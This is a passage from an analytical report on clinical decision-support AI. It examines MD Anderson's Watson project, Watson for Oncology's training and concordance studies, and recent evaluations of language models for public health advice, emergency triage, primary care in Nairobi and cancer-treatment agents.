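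It is hard to tell whether the project missed its deadlines. The hospital extended IBM's contract 12 times, and the auditors found that it had paid contractors whether or not they completed the work originally agreed. Chin called this inaccurate in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She said her team had reviewed the work before paying for it, but the work no longer matched a contract written 18 months earlier. She considered this normal because she regarded the project as an experiment, not an IT project. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, partly agreed, accepting that the goals of such research were bound to shift. But he wrote that the records were too incomplete to determine whether the contractors had met the revised milestones.

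The auditors reviewed contracting, procurement and compliance, but excluded system development and day-to-day project management. They warned readers not to take their results as an opinion on the program's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. IBM executive Louisa Roberts was therefore right when she told BioWorld that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology". Nor can the audit be cited as proof that Watson gave bad advice or that the team ran the project incompetently.

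### The new records system

In 2016 MD Anderson replaced ClinicStation, its electronic records system, with a commercial one called Epic. The team had built the Oncology Expert Advisor to read ClinicStation, and nobody adapted it to Epic. McCallion (2017) explained in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* that the Advisor's information was going out of date as a result. For a patient in the middle of treatment, it could be missing the latest scan or change of drug.

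Reliability includes coping with changed conditions, and here a change that any hospital might make stopped the program from working properly. But most software that depends on another system would need some adaptation after such a switch. XCON needed similar upkeep whenever its catalogue changed, and Digital had a group to provide it, whereas IBM ended its support for the Oncology Expert Advisor on September 1, 2016.

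The switch to a new records system also cannot explain why the program was not already in use. Live testing had begun on October 1, 2013, more than two years earlier.

### Why the hospital never used it

IBM maintained that the project had succeeded. A spokesperson told Forbes that the program "likely could have been deployed had MD Anderson chosen to take it forward", a statement Fierce Biotech reprinted. BioWorld reported that the program had reached almost 90 percent accuracy despite the change from leukaemia to lung cancer. This figure may refer to the 88 percent precision in the later paper, which is a narrower claim than accuracy.

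IBM's statement is hard to reconcile with its earlier agreement with the university. According to the audit, both accepted that the program "is not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited its use in treating patients. That wording may have been partly a legal precaution, since IBM was about to stop supporting the program. Even so, "taking it forward" would have required more work before the hospital could use the program.

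Chin also considered it a technical success and said it could do what her team had designed it to do. Ronald DePinho, the hospital's president, told employees that the hospital had put the project on hold to develop "a more mature commercialization plan". Neither was disinterested, as DePinho was responsible for the hospital and is married to Chin.

The planned tests outside the hospital never took place. Chin told the auditors that potential partners had shown a "lack of engagement or interest", and that reviewing the security of the project's online database had taken too long. These explanations could be true of different hospitals, but Dinsmore finds them inconsistent because a hospital with no interest would never get as far as a security review. He argues more convincingly that the team had about 30 months between the board's approval and the end of IBM's support, which should have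 been long enough for a security review.

He argues less convincingly that messy records cannot have been a serious obstacle, because the team would not otherwise have asked to add more cancers. Teams often expand projects before solving the hard problems, and the published scores for treatment histories show that the problem of messy records was still unsolved.

Chin told STAT that the decisive obstacle was a shortage of data. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which small groups respond to a treatment and which suffer side effects, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more. The shortage was an obstacle to improving on the best existing care, but a program that only passed on what MD Anderson's doctors already knew could have worked with less data.

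The contract may have given the hospital another reason to stop. If the pilot had become fully operational, MD Anderson would have owed IBM about a third of the value it got from Watson, and at least $450,000 a month. Dinsmore, who quotes this clause, says that the hospital treated only about 300 patients a year for the disease it started with. The minimum fee would have come to $18,000 per patient. Adding more cancers would have spread the cost over more patients, but the program would have needed more training and testing before it was ready for those cancers.

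The software's failure to read treatment histories accurately is the clearest evidence against it. The people in charge were responsible for the purchasing violations, the shifting goals and the missing outside tests, though poor software could have contributed to the missing tests by giving other hospitals little reason to take part. The evidence does not show which of these problems mattered most. Like MYCIN, MD Anderson's program never got far enough for its advice to succeed or fail with patients.

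After the audit, the university invited bids from new partners and did not exclude IBM. IBM told STAT that Chin's work had been separate from Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries were already using to help treat patients.

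## Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology went further than the Texas project because hospitals used it when deciding how to treat patients. In 2012 IBM arranged for Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train Watson to recommend treatments. IBM began selling the product in Asia a few years later. By mid-2018 it covered 13 cancers, and IBM said 230 hospitals used it.

### How doctors trained it

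Hospital staff entered facts about the patient, such as age, cancer stage, earlier treatments and test results. Watson then sorted the possible treatments into three color-coded groups. Green treatments were "recommended" because strong evidence supported them. Orange treatments were "for consideration" as suitable alternatives. Red treatments were "not recommended" because there was strong evidence against them or a specific reason not to give them to the patient. Watson also displayed published studies about the treatments.

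Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering decided which treatments belonged in which group. STAT's reporters sat in on one session for their 2017 investigation, which Scientific American republished. Three oncologists, specialising in surgery, radiation and drugs, went through different kinds of bladder cancer patient with five IBM engineers. They had trouble with patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and there was also little evidence for another option, more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation specialist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that they did not have a trial to support every decision, but they still had to assign each treatment to a colour group.

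The doctors and engineers also gave Watson training cases, each labelled with the treatment the doctors preferred. Many were what IBM called "synthetic" cases, which described hypothetical patients. Watson learned to reproduce the doctors' preferences rather than learning from whether patients lived or died after a treatment.

Using synthetic cases can be reasonable. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that it had started with the records of past patients in 2014, but IBM found synthetic cases more suitable. Old records show what doctors prescribed at the time, and standards of care had changed quickly since then. Doctors can also invent cases to cover treatments that few of their own patients received, but they may leave out the complications that real patients have.

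Training Watson was a lot like building an expert system. MYCIN's specialists had supplied rules, while Watson's mostly supplied labelled examples, but both programs' advice depended on what a few experts thought to include. Watson also needed similar upkeep. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told STAT that the guidelines for all patients with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation. To update Watson, his team had to add the new literature and new cases. By 2017, training Watson in seven types of cancer had taken nearly six years.

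### What people thought they were buying

*The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role of the physician* reports that by December 2015 Watson had taken in nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals, and was adding about 10,000 scientific articles a month. Watson used this library to find studies to show alongside its recommendations, but the recommendations themselves came from its training.

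IBM did not make this clear. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, denied that relying on one hospital biased the advice, saying that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general. A sales representative claimed that Watson could identify new approaches to cancer care. Some customers were confused as a result. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that using Watson was like getting a "worldwide consultation". The head of a hospital group in New Jersey thought Watson contained information on which treatments had worked best around the world.

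Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and the study Watson displayed in support was about such patients. He could not find out why Watson had recommended the drug. If the recommendation came from Watson's training and the study came from a separate search, the study would not have explained the recommendation.

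### The internal slides

The most serious criticism came from inside IBM. In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the deputy chief health officer of Watson Health, gave two presentations that circulated widely among its managers. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported on parts of the slides. Norden described Watson's recommendations as "often inaccurate" and wrote that customers and IBM's medical specialists had found "multiple examples" of unsafe and incorrect ones.

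He put much of the blame on the training. Only one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, and nobody had asked statisticians how many cases it needed. His slides gave the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 635 for lung cancer down to 106 for ovarian cancer. These are small numbers for learning from examples. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient can occur in 1,024 combinations, almost ten times the number of ovarian cases. A program can learn general patterns without examples of every combination, but its training cases may not include an unusual complication that should change the treatment.

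One of Norden's examples was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug labeled with a prominent warning that it can cause severe or fatal bleeding. Doctors should not give it to a patient who is already bleeding seriously.

The case probably did not involve a real patient. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case was part of IBM's testing of the system, and nothing in STAT's report contradicts this. The documents did not mention any harm to patients, but this is only weak evidence that no patients were harmed, since the slides were about the product's quality and STAT had seen only parts of them. The example shows that Watson could make a dangerous recommendation on a point covered by the drug's own label. Nobody can work out how often it did so without knowing how many cases IBM tested.

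Norden also reported that a doctor at Jupiter had told IBM the hospital bought the product for marketing and in the hope that it would improve. The doctor added, "We can't use it for most cases." That same June, DiSanzo told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took Watson away.

IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to feedback, with 11 software releases in the previous year. Some of these added national treatment guidelines, a change similar to one of Norden's proposals. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the slides reflected a robust development process, that Watson provided safe options, and that the treating doctor had to make the decision.

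The slides are strong evidence that the product had serious problems in 2017, because their author was a senior IBM doctor with good reason to want it to succeed. They are weaker evidence about later versions. IBM also misdescribed how Watson was trained. In February 2017 its website said that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". In 2018 John Kelly, the executive in charge of the division that included Watson, said Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their results.

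### How often doctors agreed with Watson

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured its concordance, or how often it agreed with groups of doctors. The best-known study came from Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, India. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared Watson's advice for 638 breast cancers with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together. They reported agreement in 93 percent of cases. Several authors, including Norden, worked for IBM. Another author was Edward Shortliffe, who had developed MYCIN.

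*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology. The table shows some of its figures, along with a pooled result from *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) and the result of an unpublished Danish test that STAT reported in 2017. The third column counts only cases where the doctors chose a treatment that Watson marked green. The fourth also counts cases where they chose one marked orange.

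| Country and cancer | Patients | "Recommended" only | "Recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| South Korea, colon | 656 | 49% | 66% |
| South Korea, colon and rectum | 69 | 46% | 87% |
| South Korea, stomach | 65 | 42% | 88% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| China, lung | 149 | 42% | 66% |
| China, stomach | 235 | 43% | 54% |
| China, colon and rectum (Wenzhou) | 175 | 44% | 67% |
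| China, colon and rectum (Shanghai) | 250 | 81% | 91% |
| Denmark, one hospital | not reported | not reported | about 33%, method not reported |
| Pooled, up to nine studies | 2,463 and 1,807 | 53% | 82% |

The Danish hospital decided not to buy the product. The pooled row has two patient totals because one of the nine studies did not provide the figures needed for the last column.

### How the counting raises the figure

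*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson's advice with doctors' choices for 65 stomach cancer patients at Gil Medical Center in Korea. The doctors' choice was among Watson's green treatments for 27 patients and among its orange treatments for another 30. Counting the orange treatments as agreement raises the concordance rate from 42 percent (27 of 65) to 88 percent (57 of 65).

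One argument for the higher figure is that cancer specialists often have several reasonable options, so a doctor who picks one of Watson's alternatives has not really contradicted it. But the figure also depends on how many alternatives Watson lists. Suppose doctors choose equally often among ten treatments, and a program with no information about the patient marks one of them green and four orange. The doctors' choice will be the green treatment 10 percent of the time and one of the five marked treatments 50 percent of the time. In *Journal Review* (2018), Enrico Coiera, who studies health informatics, complained that the Manipal paper did not report how long Watson's lists were. He suggested reporting how far down the list the doctors' choice appeared.

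Coiera's more serious objection was that the 93 percent was measured after the tumour board had reconsidered the cases where its decision differed from Watson's advice. The researchers asked for this second review because the board had made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave its advice in 2016, when newer treatments were available. They did not tell the board what Watson had advised. Before the review, agreement was 73 percent, or 46 percent for green treatments alone.

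The board did not reconsider the cases where it had originally agreed with Watson, so the second look could raise the figure but not lower it. The board had agreed with Watson in about 466 of the 638 cases. If it had changed its mind in a tenth of those, the final figure would have been about 86 percent. Nobody knows the real number, and Coiera trusted only the first comparison.

The study also left out four rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on. INTERNIST-I's developers had dropped cases for the same reason. Two oncology fellows read each patient's record and entered the relevant facts by hand, so Watson did not have to read records, the task that had given the Texas team so much trouble. The 93 percent therefore measures how well Watson did after two trained doctors had prepared the case.

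Norden was even harsher in his slides, where he wrote that IBM's concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". A post on IBM's blog, signed with the title he held at the company, praised the Manipal study for "helping reinforce the value of Watson".

### Why the results varied so much

Even within one Chinese study, Watson's agreement with doctors ranged from 12 percent for stomach cancer to 96 percent for ovarian cancer, though the study included only 24 ovarian cancer patients. Some of this variation had little to do with whether Watson's advice was medically sound.

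Local guidelines explained much of the disagreement between Watson and doctors in China. Doctors there often treat stomach cancer with SOX, a combination of the drugs S-1 and oxaliplatin, which Watson did not offer. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that SOX accounted for 55 of the 107 disagreements. If Watson had listed it as an acceptable alternative, agreement would have risen from 54 to 78 percent. For lung cancer, Zhou and colleagues report that adding two treatments commonly used in China would have raised agreement from 66 to 93 percent.

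Watson also recommended drugs that patients could not get or afford. In one Chinese study, its recommendations matched the doctors' for only 27.5 percent of patients with metastatic breast cancer. About 40 percent of the disagreements arose because China had not yet approved a class of drugs that Watson recommended. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

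In the Korean colon cancer study, Watson's agreement with doctors on metastatic disease fell after Korean insurance began to pay for biologic drugs, a newer kind of cancer drug. Doctors started to prescribe these drugs widely, but Watson still tended to recommend older chemotherapy. Agreement was 64 percent for patients treated before the insurance change and 20 percent for those treated after it.

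Agreement between Watson and doctors varied with patients' age in several studies. At Manipal, it was lower for most groups of older patients than for those under 45. In *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) explain that Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin for patients over 70 because the drug can damage nerves. Coiera suggested that disagreement could also arise when doctors decide against aggressive treatment for an older patient because of other illnesses, which Watson might not take into account.

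Two cases that Zhou and colleagues describe are more worrying because Watson's advice didn't fit the individual patient. One patient had lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard combination of chemotherapy and radiation, which might have let the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill the patient, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. The other patient had colon cancer and a blood test that indicated poor kidney function, so Watson ruled out a common drug combination. The doctors suspected the problem was temporary, repeated the test a week later, and gave the drugs when the result had improved.

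Low agreement alone is therefore poor evidence of bad advice. Kim and colleagues checked both Watson and their hospital's doctors against the main American guidelines, which often allow several treatments for the same patient. The doctors' choices complied for 97 percent of patients and Watson's green recommendations for 88 percent, yet the two matched for only 46 percent. But in a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, doctors disagreed with Watson in 44 percent of cases and attributed a third of these disagreements to Watson's departing from the American guidelines. That would be about one patient in seven, and it supports a complaint in Norden's slides that Memorial Sloan Kettering's advice deviated from the guidelines.

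Advice that suits New York, though, is still not dependable for a hospital in Seoul or Copenhagen. IBM said that hospitals could customise Watson. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand added Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, but its doctors saw little point in having Watson repeat what they had just entered.

Much simpler programs did better on this measure. Wu and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of programs that follow published guidelines step by step, as a flowchart does. In seven of the studies, the programs agreed with doctors in between 81 and 99 percent of cases. In the eighth, a program for choosing skin cancer patients for a particular kind of surgery agreed with them in 45 percent. Researchers tested most of these programs in the countries where they were developed, which made the task easier than Watson's. But the results suggest that IBM could have achieved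 high agreement with doctors by using old-fashioned methods and local guidelines.

### Whether patients did better

Even perfect agreement with doctors would not have shown that Watson helped anyone. A program that always gives the same advice as a hospital's doctors doesn't change how their patients are treated, though it could save time or help at another hospital with less expert doctors. To improve on the doctors' decisions, the program has to sometimes disagree with them and be right, but a concordance study counts those cases against it.

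Concordance measures how often Watson agrees with a tumour board, but not which of them is right when they disagree. If they disagree on 10 patients in 100, concordance is 90 percent whether Watson is right about all ten, in which case the hospital should follow it, or the board is, in which case the hospital should ignore Watson. Vincent The, whose company was helping to introduce Watson in the Netherlands, told STAT that he was not interested in concordance and wanted to know whether Watson would challenge doctors' thinking.

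A few studies did look at survival. Among the 235 stomach cancer patients Tian and colleagues followed, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the rest. Two studies of colorectal cancer also found better survival among patients whose treatment matched: *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and the Shanghai study, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*.

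Watson's advice could not have caused the difference of more than 13 months, because Tian and colleagues entered the patients into Watson after doctors had already treated them. The two groups also differed from the start. About 92 percent of the patients whose treatment did not match Watson's advice had stage III or IV cancer, compared with 79 percent of the others. A large difference remained after the researchers adjusted for stage and a few other factors.

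Another reason for doubt is that about half of the patients whose treatment did not match received SOX, and Tian and colleagues cite evidence that SOX works about as well as the alternatives. If it does, receiving SOX cannot explain why the group died so much sooner. It seems more likely that patients who got unusual treatments were often sicker in ways the data did not capture. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about the colorectal results, because advanced cancer was associated with both lower agreement and shorter survival.

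A proper test would have randomly assigned some patients or hospitals to use Watson and compared their results with those of the rest. IBM had not completed any study of Watson's effect on patients by September 2017, when hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it. Norden told STAT that requiring a trial before selling it would have been like requiring a randomised trial of parachutes. But in his slides that June, he had warned that a rigorous study at that point could be "embarrassing at best" and might seriously damage the business. He also thought the product, as designed, was unlikely to save money or improve the quality of care.

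The parachute comparison is poor. People who jump from a plane without a parachute almost always die, so the benefit of a parachute is obvious without a trial. Cancer patients at these hospitals already had doctors, and nobody knew whether Watson improved on them.

### The end of the business

Kelly said in 2017 that IBM had "bet the ranch" on health care, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reproduced by Low (2018). IBM had spent almost $5 billion since 2015 buying companies with medical data and expertise. In August 2018 the newspaper reported, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson.

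IBM later stopped selling Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative that year. The sale is weak evidence about the quality of Watson's cancer advice, because the business mostly sold other products, including insurance data and software for medical images. As with the expert-system vendors of the 1980s, IBM could have lost interest in the business even if the cancer product had worked well.

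### What its defenders valued

Some doctors who used Watson for Oncology thought it was useful. S. P. Somashekhar, who led the Manipal study, said that about 20 physicians on his tumour board studied their cases for a week and then discussed them for an hour. For every case they discussed, they had no time for five others. Watson could produce advice on any of those within seconds. Zhou and colleagues cite a small Chinese study in which Watson saved an average of about eight minutes per case.

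At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, doctors used Watson to give patients a packet describing the possible treatments, with the relevant articles. Uhn Lee, who ran the program, said Watson also made it easier for junior doctors to question their seniors, because everyone could see the survival figures on a screen. These benefits came mostly from collecting information and presenting it clearly. They did not require Watson to rank the treatments correctly, although a bad ranking could still mislead patients and junior doctors.

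The strongest argument for Watson was that it could bring specialist knowledge to doctors who lacked it. In an American study, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence on novice and expert oncologists*, Wu and colleagues examined this using 88 breast cancer cases. They reported that breast cancer experts agreed with Watson 80.8 percent of the time whether or not they saw its advice. Oncologists with little experience of breast cancer agreed with it 62.5 percent of the time before seeing its advice and 87.9 percent after.

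The less experienced doctors changed their decisions, and if the experts' choices were usually right, many of the changes were probably improvements. But they ended up agreeing with Watson more often than the experts did, so they may have accepted some recommendations that an expert would have rejected.

This matters most at a hospital like UB Songdo, in Mongolia's capital, which had no cancer specialists. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at Bumrungrad and whose company owned most of UB Songdo, told STAT that doctors there followed Watson's suggestions almost 100 percent of the time. He considered Watson incredibly beneficial for patients who would otherwise have seen a generalist with little or no cancer training. He may well have been right, since even imperfect specialist advice can be much better than none. But Memorial Sloan Kettering's assurance that the treating doctor would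 make the final judgement offered these patients little protection, because their doctors were poorly placed to recognise a bad recommendation.

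## Language models giving medical and cancer advice

At the hospital in Mongolia, a generalist still read Watson's suggestions before a patient acted on them. Many people now ask a chatbot medical questions directly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys suggesting that one in six American adults does so at least once a month. A language model avoids some of the work that held Watson back, because it can read a patient's own description of a problem and answer questions about any disease without anyone preparing training cases for each type of cancer.

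### Why good answers did not reach the public

Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

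The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms, choose an action and name any relevant conditions. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
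|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Participants using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

Participants who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47 percent of the control group did.

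When participants described the symptoms in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations. Even when they did, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 39 percent were right, only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

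The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

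Like MYCIN and Watson for Oncology, the models did well when trained people had prepared the case, but a patient may not know which symptoms to mention.

Ordinary tests did not predict this. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, even when people using them scored below 20 percent on the scenarios. Simulated patients, played by another language model, were much better than people at naming conditions, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

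The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. A model that asked more questions, as a doctor does, might draw out much of the information that people leave out.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety evaluation of it, published the following month. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the chatbot on triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and three physicians independently assigned each to one of four levels, from non-urgent to emergency. The researchers ran every case under 16 conditions, varying details such as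 the patient's race or whether the description played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers.

ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies, according to the abstract reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The chatbot recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get a medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary for family physicians, adds that the chatbot rated 65 percent of non-urgent cases too urgent and did well on the two urgency levels in between.

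Any system that favours the middle of the scale would show some of this pattern. For example, a program that told every patient to see a doctor within a day or two would score well on the middle levels and miss every emergency. The 960 answers also come from only 60 cases, so a few badly misjudged emergencies could account for much of the 52 percent.

*ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026) reports that playing down the symptoms made the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice 11.7 times as high. This is worrying because real patients and their families often play symptoms down. Race and gender made no significant difference. Messages offering crisis help appeared inconsistently in cases that involved suicidal thoughts.

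DHInsights (2026) describes a case in which the chatbot's explanation correctly identified the danger of early respiratory failure, but the chatbot advised waiting. The explanation was a poor guide to how the chatbot had reached its advice, as were the studies that Watson for Oncology displayed.

### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check decisions a clinician has already made. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that Penda started with something closer to an expert system. In 2019 and 2020 it built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records. Together with other improvements, these raised the share of care that followed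 national guidelines to over 90 percent within a year, from a national baseline of 40 percent. But the trees could not cover most of what a clinician sees in a day.

Penda introduced a language-model tool called AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get its feedback, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. They also often ignored correct advice.

Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically whenever a clinician finished part of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician can choose to read, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

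Small design details mattered a great deal. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning appeared. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. After the launch, staff who watched clinicians at work found that the answers were arriving too late, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

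Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians at 15 clinics access to the new version in early 2025. For the others, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then had respected clinicians coach their colleagues, and it showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest.

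The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in about 49 percent of visits with the tool, compared with about 57 percent without it. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 percent and could have been chance.

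The typical visit took about three minutes longer with the tool, which is far less time than a MYCIN consultation took. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent.

The final colour for the diagnosis was some guide to how likely clinicians were to be wrong, but green did not rule out an error. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits where the colour was red, 35 percent where it was yellow and 21 percent where it was green.

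These results have some weaknesses. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Patients whose clinician had the tool did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39 percent of patients answered.

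An infant with low oxygen died during the first month of the study. AI Consult had correctly recommended oxygen in several red alerts, but at that time the software did not reliably display alerts on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Penda's audit of 100 cases from the first version had also found no unsafe advice. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the period when the first version was in use. The records came from 16 Kenyan clinics, probably Penda's, and 7.8 percent contained actively harmful recommendations. At that rate, an audit of 100 cases would find none only about three times in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. Of the 115 harmful recommendations,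 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone after the tool gave its advice.

### A randomised trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a trial of AI Consult whose main measure was patient outcomes. IBM had sold Watson for Oncology without such a trial.

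The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The researchers counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

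The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers found that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, as in the earlier study. Better recorded decisions may eventually lead to healthier patients, but neither study has shown this.

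An expert panel examined 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 percent of these cases, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28 percent. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so more active coaching might have produced a larger effect. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, still describe the effects of such tools on patients as uncertain.

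### Agents that plan cancer treatment

Research on language models in oncology still looks a lot like the research on Watson. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues found 31 studies that compared models with tumour boards or treatment guidelines (*Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, 2026).

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) turned GPT-4 into an agent by giving it tools for cancer care. The agent could measure tumours on scans, look for signs of mutations in images of tissue, search a database of cancer genes, and consult about 6,800 medical documents. For one patient, it measured a tumour on scans from different dates, calculated that the tumour had grown 3.89-fold, and looked up the patient's mutations.

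The 20 patients in the test were invented, and four experts judged the answers. GPT-4 alone supplied 30 percent of the points the experts expected in a treatment plan, while the agent supplied 87 percent. Of the agent's 245 statements, 223 (91 percent) were correct, 16 were wrong and six were potentially harmful. The abstract reports the 91 percent as a share of cases, but it is a share of statements. The agent made about 12 statements per patient, so if the errors were scattered at random, about a third of the patients would have received an answer with no mistakes (0.91 to the 12th power). About a quarter of the agent's citations were irrelevant or wrong.

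Some of the same researchers built a second agent, MIRA, which they describe in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026). MIRA works in a simulated hospital record system, where it can question a patient, order tests, prescribe drugs and schedule operations. On 311 real past cases from an emergency department, it made the right diagnosis 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent for four fully qualified specialists working under the same conditions.

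MIRA's result is much stronger than MYCIN's narrow lead over the Stanford faculty. But every patient had one of eight diseases, so the test could not show how MIRA would handle any other disease. Another language model played the patients, answering from doctors' notes, and the Oxford-led study found that simulated patients were poor predictors of how real people fare with a chatbot.

### Comparisons with tumour boards

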